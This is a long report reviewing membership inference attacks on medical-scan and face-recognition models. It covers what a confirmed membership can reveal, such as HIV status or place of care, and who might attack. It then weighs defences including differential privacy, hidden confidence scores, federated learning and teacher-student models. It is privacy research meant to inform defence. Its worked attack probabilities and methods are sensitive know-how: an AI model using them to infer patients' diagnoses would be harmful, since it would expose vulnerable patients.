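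If a clinic trains a model only on scans from its HIV patients, confirming that a person's scan was in the training set reveals that they have HIV. Suppose an attacker initially puts the chance that a particular person is in this cohort at 1%, and the attack flags 20% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Among 10,000 such people, 100 would be members, and the attack would flag 20 of them and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members. A flagged person would therefore have about a 67% chance of being in the cohort. A negative result would lower the chance only from 1% to 0.8%, because the attack misses 80 of the 100 members.

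In other cohorts some members don't have the disease, so the attacker needs one more step:

chance of disease = m × q + (1 − m) × r

Here m is the chance that the person is a member, q is the share of members who have the disease, and r is the share of non-members who have it. The table uses the same attack and 1% prior for three cohorts, and r is set to 0.5%, an invented figure.

| Training data | Members with the disease (q) | Chance of disease before the attack | Chance of disease after a flag |
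|---|---|---|---|
| An HIV clinic's patients | 100% | 1.5% | 67% |
| Equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| A general screening programme | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the attacker is as sure of membership as in the first and has learned nothing about the disease. More certainty wouldn't help. If the programme had examined half of the women in its area, the prior would be 50% and a flag would raise the chance of membership to 99.5%, but the chance of disease would still be 0.5%. The attacker would learn that the woman went for screening, which anyone with her mammogram knows. (If the attack flags suspicious mammograms more readily than normal ones, as the patient-level audit suggests it might, a flag would say a little about the disease too.)

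A confirmed membership reveals the most new information when the people in the cohort share something that their scans don't show. An attacker with a CT scan of a large lung tumour can learn about the tumour from a radiologist, without a model. But HIV, psychiatric diagnoses and addiction usually leave no mark on a chest X-ray, so membership in a cohort of people with one of these conditions would reveal it.

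Attackers face a further difficulty when everyone in a cohort has the same disease. LiRA and RMIA need the record's correct label, which in such a cohort is often a detail of the disease. In Knolle and colleagues' immunotherapy example, the model predicts whether the treatment will work, and anyone who knows the outcome already knows about the cancer. An attacker without the label could try both possible labels and flag the person if either score is high enough. At worst, this doubles the false positives. In the HIV example, the 67% would drop to about 50%, still a large rise from 1%.

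The formula may be wrong to assume that the people an attack flags by mistake are no more likely than anyone else to have the disease. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* reports that mistaken flags tend to fall on records similar to a member's. If the disease shows on scans, some of those similar records will come from people who have it, so the attacker can get a person's diagnosis right even when that person isn't a member.

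### Where and when someone received care

Membership can reveal the institution or place where a person received care, as Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. This applies to several datasets in the patient-level audit. MIMIC-IV-ED comes from one emergency department in Boston, and EMBED comes from four Emory University hospital sites in Atlanta. Membership in ReXGradient-160K, which Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used, would reveal much less about place because its X-rays come from 70 institutions.

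If the developers state which years their scans come from, membership also reveals roughly when the person was scanned. If the hospital releases a new version of the model every year, the date can be narrowed further.

Where a person was treated can be sensitive by itself. An employer could infer imprisonment or addiction from the name of a prison hospital or an addiction clinic, and a violent ex-partner could learn which city someone now lives in. But an attacker who has a scan usually knows where it was taken, from the file or the accompanying letter. They would learn more by using a scan from one hospital to find out whether another hospital has treated the same person. This attack has to work with a different image from the one used in training.

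### Linking a nameless scan to a hospital's records

An attacker may also have scans without names or reports, for example from a research release. If confirming membership links one of these scans to a particular hospital's collection, whatever else the attacker knows about that collection may apply to the person scanned.

In the experiment that matched nameless X-rays to radiologists' reports, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues gave the attacker each X-ray's type of view and the patient's sex and age band. When they added the year of the X-ray, 99 of the 100 clearest matches were correct. Much of that accuracy came from the year, which left a typical X-ray with only 24 candidate reports. Guessing among the candidates would have been right for about 20 of those 100.

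The attack's accuracy also fell from 68% to 41% when 5% of the entries for each attribute were wrong, and to 56% when the researchers removed the correct report for a quarter of the X-rays. The attacker could not tell which X-rays had lost their report, because the clarity of a match predicted this no better than chance. A membership attack could in principle provide this information by showing whether a patient was in the collection at all. Nobody seems to have combined the two attacks, and the attacker would still need the reports, which hospitals guard more closely than images.

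### Attackers with part of a record

Most experiments give the attacker an exact copy of the training record. Knolle and colleagues dropped this assumption for emergency-department records and electrocardiograms. They trained models on complete records, then queried them with copies that had some values replaced by zeros.

For emergency patients, the models predicted hospital admission from records with 64 features. In the test meant to be realistic, the attacker knew 20 of these features: age, sex, the pain score, the urgency rating, six measurements such as temperature and blood pressure, and which of ten common complaints the patient had. Another test kept only the ten features that best predict admission. For the electrocardiograms, the attacker had either short stretches of the recording or only lead I, one of its 12 channels. With this partial information, attacks were generally less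 successful, but some patients still had high attack AUCs.

"Realistic" seems generous for the emergency records, because a colleague who drove the patient to hospital would know their age, sex and complaint, but not the blood pressure that a nurse measured on arrival. The lead I test seems closer to everyday life, since many smartwatches record a similar trace, but Knolle and colleagues took lead I from the same ten-second recording that the models had trained on. A watch would record different heartbeats.

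Nobody seems to have tested how well an attack works with a cropped X-ray or a phone photograph of a film. The small models in the audit took images only 64 pixels wide, so a thumbnail of the original scan would be enough to attack them, but most clinical models need more detail.

### A different image of the same person

An attacker is more likely to have some image of a person than the exact image that a hospital used. Li, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning*, tested an attack that doesn't need the exact image, on models that recognize pedestrians from whole-body camera images. Such a model turns each image into an embedding, and training pulls the embeddings of one person's images together. They found that the embeddings of new images of that person also lie closer together than those of someone whose images weren't used in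 training. Their attack measures how tightly the embeddings cluster, so it needs several images of the person.

They tested it on 150 people whose images the model had trained on and 150 others:

| Images the attacker has | Accuracy on Market-1501 | Accuracy on PRID-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Only new images of the person | 67% | 74% |
| Half new, half from the training set | 82% | 79% |
| Only images from the training set | 92% | 78% |

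With new images, the attack made too many mistakes to be useful against individuals. On Market-1501, it identified 50% of members and wrongly flagged about 17% of non-members. If 10% of the people tested were members, only about a quarter of its flags would be right. People with many training images were easier to identify, which is worrying for patients who have frequent scans. On PRID-2011, the attack found 97% of the people with the most images and 76% of those with the fewest.

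No published study appears to have run this test on medical scans. The study by He and colleagues tested only whether their model had trained on one exact slice. Knolle, Menten and colleagues came closest with their study of memorization bias, but they did not measure how well an attacker could use the traces they found in predictions for returning patients.

Matching two scans of one person, without any model under attack, is much easier. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network correctly judged whether two X-rays came from the same person 95.6% of the time, with an AUC of 0.994. In the 2021 preprint of the same title, they add that the network still works when the shape of the chest changes between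 images, and argue that the method should also work on images from other hospitals.

The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) calls this result "unremarkable". The group would be surprised if two sets of images of the same person could not be matched with reasonable success. It thinks the danger depends on whether an intruder has a nearly complete register of comparable images with names attached. Few outsiders have one, though a hospital, an insurer or a thief with a stolen archive might have part of one.

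Researchers have extended matching to other kinds of scan, often for good reasons. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, match chest X-rays to catch images filed under the wrong patient. Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024), in *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, do the same for CT scans from different manufacturers' machines. *Optic Disc Fundus Images Retain Biometric Identity Signals Under Deep Learning* reports signs of a person's identity in photographs of the back of the eye.

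Matching needs the images, however, so a membership attack matters when a hospital keeps them private and releases only the model.

### Photographs of faces

Anyone can find photographs of a named person online, so an attack on a face recognition system avoids the main obstacle in the X-ray case. But these systems normally return an embedding or a similarity score rather than confidences, so LiRA and RMIA do not apply directly, and researchers instead measure how tightly the embeddings of a person's photographs cluster.

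In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 models to measure how much a model's embeddings reveal about who was in its training set. They varied the network size, the training formula, the length of training and the number of people in the training set. The simplest of their four measures is the average similarity between a person's photographs. If three photographs of a woman have pairwise similarities of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.77, her score is 0.77. A higher score suggests that the person was in the training set.

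These are the attack AUCs after the longest training, for members and non-members from the same collection of photographs:

| People in the training set | Best single measure | All four measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

The number of people in the training data affected leakage far more than the network or the training formula did. Models trained on 1,000 people also recognized faces poorly, with error rates of about 34% on a benchmark balanced by ethnicity, compared with about 3% for models trained on 100,000. A useful general-purpose system therefore leaks much less than the models in the top row. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 means catching about 3% of members at a false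 positive rate of 0.1%. If 1% of the people tested were members, only about 22% of those flagged would be members. But a hospital that trains a face model on a few thousand patients would be near the top of the table, where leakage is highest.

The members' photographs came from the same collection that the models had trained on, so an attacker with a new holiday photo would probably do worse, as the pedestrian experiment suggests. But the results may also understate the risk, because Öztürk and Marcel measured only averages, and their four measures use only part of the information in the embeddings.

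They also found that differences between members' and non-members' photographs can inflate the AUC, the same problem that makes the attacks on public X-ray models hard to interpret. When the non-members' photographs included profile views, the AUC rose by the equivalent of 0.26 at 100,000 people, while training accounted for only 0.21 above chance. An audit that took its non-members from a different collection could therefore report a strong attack when the attack was mostly detecting head position.

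Earlier tests on face models were much smaller. Öztürk and Marcel cite accuracies of up to 99% for FACE-AUDITOR, which uses similarity scores to test models that learn each face from a few examples. DeAlcala and colleagues reached up to 90% on three models in *Is My Data in Your AI?* (2024), but they needed access to the values inside the network.

Researchers trained the models in the 180-model study themselves, and nobody appears to have published a membership test of a commercial face recognition system. The result of such a test would be hard to check. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), a bias audit of services from Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, notes that the firms share no information about their training data. An outsider could get a score for a person but would have no known members for setting a threshold.

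However, an attacker may be able to find out which dataset a model was trained on. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 face models, each on a different dataset of computer-generated faces. A model tends to spread out the faces it was trained on, so they looked for the dataset whose faces were least similar to one another in the model's embeddings. This method identified the right computer-generated dataset every time. In six of the 11 cases, it also identified a real dataset used to build the image generator, while a random choice among the seven candidates would have been right about one time in six. If the real dataset is public, the attacker can then look for the person in it.

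Confirming that someone is in a face dataset usually reveals little, because developers collect most of these photographs from the internet and membership shows only that the person's picture was online. It may still matter to the person. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports that the official site for WebFace42M, a very large face collection, no longer works. People who want to know whether they were in it may be able to find out only by testing models trained on it. That audit looked for people who appear in both training sets and benchmarks, but mostly reported totals to avoid linking individuals without their consent.

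If a clinic trained a model on photographs of patients with a rare genetic syndrome, an attacker would need only a person's pictures from social media to test for membership, and a confirmed membership would reveal that the person has the syndrome. Head scans may carry some of the same risk, because a computer can reconstruct the face from them. Hospitals can remove the face before sharing scans, with mixed results. In *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy*, face recognition software matched original brain MRI scans to altered ones with an AUC of 0.94 after one removal tool and 0.59 after another. The study compared scans with scans, so it doesn't show that the software could match a photograph to a scan.

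### Whether membership alone is a harm

Tonekaboni and colleagues write that "simply detecting membership does not alone indicate a privacy risk," especially when the training data carry no names. They focus on what a model reveals and whether it learned this from one patient or from general medical knowledge. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it should not suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's training record mentions the disease.

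One study tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on coded hospital records. Given only a patient's age, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses such as substance abuse little better than chance. It did better when given the first 50 codes of the patient's record, but those codes carry medical information that would help any good model, even one that had not memorized the patient. To tell memorization from general medical knowledge, the researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. In one example, the model still predicted hepatitis C for similar ages, which points to general knowledge. The study's membership inference attack found no statistically significant difference between 10,000 records from the training and test groups.

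That is a sensible way to judge a model that produces records, but it fits scan classifiers less well. Removing names from the training data doesn't help a patient whose attacker has a named scan, because the attacker already knows whose scan it is. Tonekaboni and colleagues also say that a successful attack puts someone at significant risk if the information used in it identifies a single person. If the matching results hold up, a chest X-ray identifies a person nearly as well as a fingerprint, so a reliable attack on an X-ray model would count as a risk by their rule.

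Narrow cohorts are common in medicine because researchers who study a disease start by collecting people who have it. Eniolade notes that limited training sets are common in clinical AI and that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorize more. Even Jebreel and colleagues, who doubt the threat in general, accept that revealing membership in a narrow cohort can violate a person's privacy.

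### Who would want the answer

An insurer may have a scan from an earlier claim, but it will often have the diagnosis from the same claim. It gains most in the case Knolle describes, where the applicant's illness predates the policy. An employer that requires a chest X-ray from new staff has the image and a reason to be curious, but its prior for any one applicant and any one clinic is very low. A relative has a much higher prior and may have the patient's scans on a disc at home, but could also read the letter that came with the disc.

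An extortionist could target many people at once. Suppose a thief has named X-rays of 100,000 people but no diagnoses, and 1% of those people belong to the HIV cohort. The attack from the earlier example would flag 200 members and 99 others. The thief might email threats to all 299 and accept being wrong a third of the time. The 99 people whose scans were never used to train the model would be threatened over an illness they don't have, and an employer who acted on the same list would wrongly turn them away.

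Some people would run the test to find out whether their own data was used. Öztürk and Marcel describe membership inference as a way for individuals or regulators to check whether a developer used a person's data. Li, Rezaei and Liu consider an auditor who suspects that a surveillance system was trained on people's data against their will.

There seems to be no public record of anyone using membership inference against a real patient. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients*, classifies the audit by Knolle and colleagues as an incident in which harm has occurred, but its explanation is AI-generated and wrongly describes a laboratory demonstration on research datasets as an actual breach.

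Ordinary leaks of patient records are well documented. Tonekaboni and colleagues mention a $20 million lawsuit against Stanford Hospital over one. A thief who steals hospital records gets the diagnoses directly, which is probably the main reason to expect few membership attacks for now. But the lack of known membership attacks is limited evidence that they don't happen, because an attacker who downloads a model can run it on their own computer, where the hospital can't see the queries. A person who is refused a job or charged a higher premium also has no way to trace the decision back to a scan.

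## What protection costs in diagnostic accuracy

Differential privacy is the main defence against membership inference that puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn, but it usually makes a diagnostic model less accurate. Knolle, who recommends it, told Physics World that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted it. According to *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, most deployed machine-learning models, if not all, have no formal privacy protection.

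### Clipping, noise and a running total

In ordinary training, each scan in a batch pulls the parameters in the direction that would lower its own loss, and the training program averages the pulls. A scan unlike the others can pull much harder than they do and leave a trace. Differentially private training, usually called DP-SGD, weakens the trace in four steps:

1. The training program draws a random batch and calculates each scan's pull, called its gradient, separately.
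2. It shortens every gradient longer than a fixed limit C to exactly that length. This is clipping.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every parameter, and divides by the batch size B.
4. It updates the model and repeats. An accounting program tracks how much privacy each update uses up and converts the total into ε.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1, a routine X-ray has a gradient of length 0.5, and the only X-ray with a rare pattern has a gradient of length 10. Clipping leaves the routine gradient unchanged and shortens the rare one to 1. The noise then obscures both.

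The guarantee compares training with and without one record. For any outcome an attacker might look for,

P(outcome, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome, trained without it) + δ

Here δ is a small allowance, which developers often set to one divided by the number of records. If the outcome is that the attack flags the record, the two probabilities are the attack's true and false positive rates. A flag can then multiply the odds of membership by at most about e^ε. The table shows the resulting limits if δ is negligible.

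| ε | Largest increase in the odds | Highest precision at a 10% prior | Highest precision at a 1% prior | Highest attack AUC for one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 3% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 times | 69% | 17% | 0.95 |
| 6 | 400 times | 98% | 80% | 0.998 |
| 9 | 8,100 times | 99.9% | 99% | 0.9999 |

These limits hold for any differentially private method. The noise in DP-SGD normally gives somewhat lower limits, but an ε of 9 still guarantees very little privacy.

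DP-SGD changes every update to a model's parameters, so the finished model gives different scores from one trained without it. In the Technical University of Munich's statement, Kaissis says that differential privacy makes small changes to the training data that "do not affect the model's calculations", which is misleading as a description of DP-SGD.

### One patient with many scans

An ε calculated per scan gives weaker protection to patients with several scans, as in the BioViL-T experiment. In the worst case, a patient's ε grows in proportion to their number of scans, so an ε of 1 per image could mean an ε of 18 for the average woman in EMBED, which is too high to be a limit in practice.

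Knolle and colleagues tested how well per-record protection covers patients, who may have several records. They used EMBED and the heart tracings of PTB-XL, where more than four in five patients contributed a single recording, and trained 200 models at each of several levels of protection. Patients' attack scores fell as protection got stronger (smaller ε). In most settings, no patient exceeded the highest attack AUC that the per-record guarantee allows, even though many had several records, but at ε = 1 some did.

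Knolle and colleagues expected this, because the guarantee never covered whole patients. A result that exceeds the limit at an ε of 1 can also fall far short of near-perfect exposure, since that limit is at most 0.73. They tuned the training settings only for an ε of 100, with 20 trials, and say separate tuning would probably improve the private models' diagnoses.

The same group's study of memorization bias shows the difference between the two guarantees more clearly. Knolle and colleagues trained private models on two collections of electrocardiograms, with ε set to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With per-record protection, many predictions for returning patients shifted towards the patients' earlier state of health, even at an ε of 1. At the loosest settings, some shifted by more than 40 percentage points.

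With per-patient protection, at most two future records showed an effect at any setting in one collection, and none did in the other. This was true even at an ε of 1,000, where the mathematical guarantee provides no meaningful protection. But at that setting, up to 74,070 of the patients' training records in the smaller collection still showed an effect, so an attacker with the original tracing would have had some signal to exploit.

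The researchers provided per-patient protection by keeping only each patient's latest training record, which cut one collection from 475,512 records to 146,332 and the other from about 6.1 million to 1.8 million. Part of the measured loss in diagnostic accuracy therefore comes from discarding data. Combining all of a patient's gradients and clipping the total once would be better because it keeps every scan. Duplicate entries for one person, or close similarities between relatives, can still weaken the protection.

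Knolle and colleagues estimate that private training took about 8,200 of the study's roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, even after they shrank the models from 14 million parameters to 1.9 million.

### Accuracy on large collections of scans

Evidence that private training can preserve accuracy comes mainly from models that start with good pretrained parameters. Berrada and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, fine-tuned pretrained models with differential privacy and came within a few percent of the best non-private results on four datasets, two of them medical. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, found that very loose privacy settings (a very large ε) could stop attackers from reconstructing training images with almost no loss of performance. They concluded that training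 on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. But reconstruction is much easier to stop than membership inference, and a very large ε sets no useful limit on membership inference.

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, ran a much larger test on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections in four countries. They fine-tuned the same 49.5-million-parameter network from five sets of starting weights to detect five findings. The table shows the diagnostic AUC averaged over the five collections.

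| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs (DINOv3) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| The same X-rays, with private pretraining | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The choice of pretrained weights affected AUC more than the privacy budget ε did. Strict privacy lowered AUC by about 0.05 for a model pretrained on chest X-rays and by about 0.18 for one pretrained on ImageNet, because the chest X-ray model has less left to learn from the noisy updates.

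Loosening the guarantee from an ε of 1 to an ε of 9 recovered only 1 of the 5 points the best model had lost, and it made the limit on the attacker's odds 3,000 times weaker. Much of the loss probably comes from clipping and the change of training method rather than from the amount of noise. A hospital that trains privately from a good chest X-ray base model therefore has little reason to choose a loose setting.

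Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a finding. Based on the average sensitivity and specificity that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured, strict privacy would add about 3 missed cases and 54 false alarms for a model pretrained on chest X-rays, and about 12 missed cases and 148 false alarms for one pretrained on ImageNet.

Training fewer parameters reduced the loss in accuracy, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains. Starting from a model pretrained on chest X-rays, with an ε of 1, LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, came within 1.8 points of the non-private model on the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR dataset and within 2.5 points on CheXpert. Full fine-tuning lost 3.8 and 5.5 points, respectively.

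*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) also reports that the loss in accuracy depends on the model's starting point. At an ε of 1, the AUC of a model pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.888 to 0.745. The AUC of a model pretrained on MIMIC fell only from 0.900 to 0.839, at a stricter ε of 0.7. A separate classifier fitted to the ImageNet model's private features reached 0.825, which suggests that the final classification step lost more accuracy than the features did. A hospital would need to train that classifier privately too before using it.

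The protection behind these accuracy figures has two gaps. In the five-collection test, the guarantee covers single X-rays, and protecting whole patients would probably lower accuracy further. With ordinary MIMIC-CXR pretraining, the patients whose X-rays trained the base model get no protection, because private fine-tuning does not hide traces of earlier training. The last row of the table shows results with this second gap closed by private pretraining at an ε of 7.93. Accuracy falls by about another 5 points when fine-tuning is also private and 2.7 points when it isn't.

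### Who loses the accuracy

Clipping shortens the longest gradients most, and these tend to come from scans that the model fits poorly, such as those showing rare diseases. Clipping therefore adds the most privacy for patients with rare diseases, but it may also reduce accuracy most for future patients with the same diseases, as Feldman's theory of memorization predicts.

The evidence of harm to particular demographic groups is milder. In the five-collection test, patients aged 70 or over usually had the lowest AUC. When training started from a chest X-ray model, strict privacy widened the gap between the best and worst age bands only from 3.9 to 4.4 points, and the worst group lost 5.9 points compared with an average of 5.1. When training started from DINOv3, the worst group lost 15.6 points compared with an average of 12.5.

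When training started from ImageNet weights, the performance gap between age groups shrank slightly, but only because the model became much worse for everyone. Starting from random parameters gave the smallest gap under strict privacy, but that model was close to guessing. A hospital that checks only the gap between groups could mistake these models for fair ones.

Berrada and colleagues found that disparities between demographic groups were no larger in their differentially private medical models than in ordinary ones. But age bands and sexes are large groups, so these results are weak evidence of how well a private model detects a disease with only 50 patients in the archive. An AUC averaged over five common findings would not show whether the model had lost the ability to detect that disease.

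### A clinic with a few hundred scans

Noise reduces accuracy most in models trained on small collections. For a fixed number of updates, the noise left in each averaged update is roughly proportional to 1/(ε × n), where n is the number of training scans. At the same ε, a clinic with 300 scans would have 40 times as much noise as a hospital with 12,000. To match the hospital's noise at ε = 1, the clinic would need an ε of about 40. The rule is rough, especially at large ε, but an ε anywhere near 40 guarantees almost no privacy.

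In the five-collection test, models pretrained on ImageNet lost the most accuracy on the smallest collection. Strict privacy lowered accuracy by 29 points on VinDr-CXR, which has 12,000 training X-rays, and by 13 to 17 points on the other four, which each have between 77,870 and 137,902. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also cite a review of 74 studies in which accuracy commonly fell at an ε near 1, and fell most in small and varied groups of patients.

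The usual choice of δ, one divided by the number of records, is also a problem for small datasets. With 300 scans, δ is 0.33%, more than three times a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that false positive rate, an attack could identify as many as 0.6% of members, so a flag could multiply the odds that a scan was in the training data by 6 instead of 2.7. A small clinic therefore needs a smaller δ, which requires even more noise.

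A matching base model can give high accuracy with little privacy loss if it already detects what the clinic wants. On VinDr-CXR, the model pretrained on chest X-rays reached an AUC of 0.905 at an ε of only 0.2, but its final layer had already learned to detect the same five findings. In seven of the study's 100 private runs, all seven starting from chest X-ray pretraining, the model was best after the first pass through the data, and further private training made it worse. A clinic in this position would get roughly the base model back, which does not help if it wants to detect something new.

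A clinic with 300 scans would do better to train only the last layer or small added weight matrices, pool its data with other clinics, or keep the model in-house. Clinics with so little data rarely have a strong reason to publish a model.

### Whether a 1% loss is too much

Jebreel and colleagues argue that in healthcare "even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences", particularly for rare diseases. They think such a loss is unwarranted because they regard membership inference as a weak threat. The measured losses support their concern about accuracy. The best private chest X-ray models lost about 2 to 5 points at a strict ε, and the loss was far larger without a matching base model.

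*Translating theory into practice* tested models for skin lesions and diabetic eye disease and found that differentially private training sometimes made leaks worse on imbalanced datasets. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which only sets an upper limit on leakage. If the limit is loose, actual leakage can rise without exceeding it. The study judged the threat insignificant in realistic imaging applications and recommended balanced data and heavy image distortion.

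Leaving patients unprotected can also harm diagnosis. Memorization bias makes models more likely to miss a new disease in returning patients, and per-patient protection nearly removed that bias. Accuracy tests use patients the model has never seen, so they measure the accuracy lost for new patients but not this benefit to returning ones. Knolle and colleagues found only a modest number of extra missed diagnoses from the bias, so removing it would only partly offset a 5-point loss in accuracy.

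The effect of privacy protection also depends on what the hospital would do without it. If the hospital would release an ordinary model to anyone, protection lowers diagnostic accuracy by 5 points. But if its lawyers would refuse to release an ordinary model, the private model benefits every clinic that would otherwise have had no model.

Losing several points of diagnostic accuracy seems hard to justify for a chest X-ray model trained on everyone a large hospital has scanned and used only inside hospitals. The same loss seems reasonable for a downloadable model trained only on patients with HIV or cancer, and a hospital unwilling to accept it should probably not publish the model. Jebreel and colleagues would also protect such patients, but with measures that reduce accuracy less.

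### Cheaper measures

Preventing overfitting should come first, because it doesn't reduce diagnostic accuracy. But it doesn't guarantee protection for any individual patient. In the audit by Knolle and colleagues, some patients had near-perfect attack scores despite such safeguards.

Developers can also hide the model's confidence. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* lists cutting off or rounding the scores among the defences. Rounding does little for the patients most at risk. For the invented patient with the unusual X-ray, models trained without the scan are about 73% confident and models trained with it are about 98% confident. Rounded to the nearest tenth, these scores become 0.7 and 1.0, which are still easy to tell apart. For the typical patient, who was already safe, 88% and 89% both become 0.9.

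Returning only "yes" or "no" removes much more. Take a blurred X-ray that gets a confidence of 0.3 from models trained without it and 0.8 from models trained with it, and assume that the logits have a standard deviation of 1:

| What the model returns | Members caught | Non-members flagged | Precision at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confidence | 20% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Only yes or no, with a cut-off of 0.5 | 92% | 20% | 34% |

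An attacker can recover some of the lost information by submitting many altered copies of the scan and checking how easily the answer changes. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks did about as well as earlier attacks that used the model's confidence scores.

Hiding a model's confidence scores and limiting queries protect much better together than separately. A query limit would obstruct attacks that use only the predicted labels, because they need many queries per scan. On its own, it does little against LiRA or RMIA, which can work with one query per scan when the scores are visible. Hiding the scores would prevent radiologists from using them to sort urgent cases or choose their own cut-off. Neither measure works for a model that people can download, since anyone with the parameters can calculate the scores.

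Restricting who may query the model does not reduce its diagnostic accuracy. Knolle and colleagues recommend strict access controls for vulnerable models, alone or together with a verifiable method such as differential privacy. Access controls keep out strangers but not a curious employee or someone with a stolen password, and they rule out publishing the weights.

To remove the few unusual records that are highly exposed, a hospital would first have to find them, which took 200 models per dataset in the audit. A repeat of the search would probably put some different patients at the top. The hospital would also lose the scans it most needs, such as the suspicious mammograms that were so common among EMBED's most exposed records.

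Removing the most vulnerable records from a training set may not protect the patients who remain. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) that when they did this, other records that had been safe became vulnerable. For example, if a hospital removes the two most unusual of three similar scans, the third becomes the only one of its kind in the training set and may become vulnerable too.

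Jebreel and colleagues argue that replacing unusual values with synthetic ones is certain to target the risky data, whereas differential privacy distorts everything. In a table, a clerk can replace an age of 104 with "over 90", but a scan has no separate column for identifying details. Lowering the resolution removes identifying detail along with detail that a radiologist needs, and a synthetic replacement for a rare tumour has to come from a generator that may itself have memorized the original.

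No published study appears to have tested yes-or-no answers, query limits or the removal of unusual records against these attacks on medical scans.

### Keeping the data at each hospital

In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them and sends back the updated model, and the cycle repeats. Because no scan leaves its hospital, people often assume that the patients are protected.

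Membership inference needs only the finished model, so federated learning leaves patients as exposed as if the hospitals had pooled their archives. It also adds a weak point, because the coordinator sees each hospital's changes to the model during training. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* points out that attackers can reverse-engineer training data from federated systems.

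Federated learning can help small clinics when combined with differential privacy. Ten clinics with 300 scans each have 3,000 between them, so at a given ε the noise is about a tenth of what one clinic would need alone.

### A second model trained on public data

A hospital can also keep its model private and share a second model trained to imitate it. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, trained "teacher" models on imaging reports and oncologists' notes from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. They used the teachers to label documents from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records. They then trained "student" models to predict those labels, without using any Dana-Farber documents.

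The student model that read clinical notes detected cancer, progression and response to treatment with an AUC above 0.90 at both Dana-Farber and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Another student, which read imaging reports, ranked patients by predicted survival as accurately as its teacher did. If the method transfers to images, a hospital could label public chest X-rays in the same way with little loss of accuracy.

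The privacy result is weak because the student model that was attacked had failed to train. A simple membership attack had an AUC of 0.71 on an overfitted teacher and 0.55 on this student, but the student gave practically the same output for every note, so its output was useless to both the attack and a doctor. Kehl and colleagues report no attack on the students that worked. The test was also small, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.59 to 0.82 for the teacher and 0.43 to 0.66 for the student.

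A student model that works could still leak information about the patients in the teacher's training data. If the teacher memorized a patient's unusual scan, it may label similar public scans differently, and the student learns from those labels. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked student models to find out who was in the teacher's training data, and concluded that training a student to imitate a teacher gives only limited privacy on its own.

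Kehl and colleagues suggest a stronger version, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). Several hospitals each train a teacher model, the teachers label the public data together, and the hospitals add noise to the combined labels before any student model is trained on them. One patient can influence only one teacher, so the noise can hide that patient's effect, and the student gets a differential privacy guarantee. The noise also makes some labels wrong, which reduces the student's accuracy.

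## Whether the law treats a shared model as patient data

A hospital that shares a model has to know whether data protection law applies to the model. If the model counts as patient data, sending it to another hospital discloses patient data, and the receiving hospital takes on duties towards people it has never treated. If the model is anonymous, data protection law does not apply, and the hospitals can share it like other software.

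### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person and sets stricter rules for health data. It does not cover anonymous information. Under Recital 26, in the regulation's preamble, a person is identifiable if the holder of the information or someone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given factors including cost, time and the available technology.

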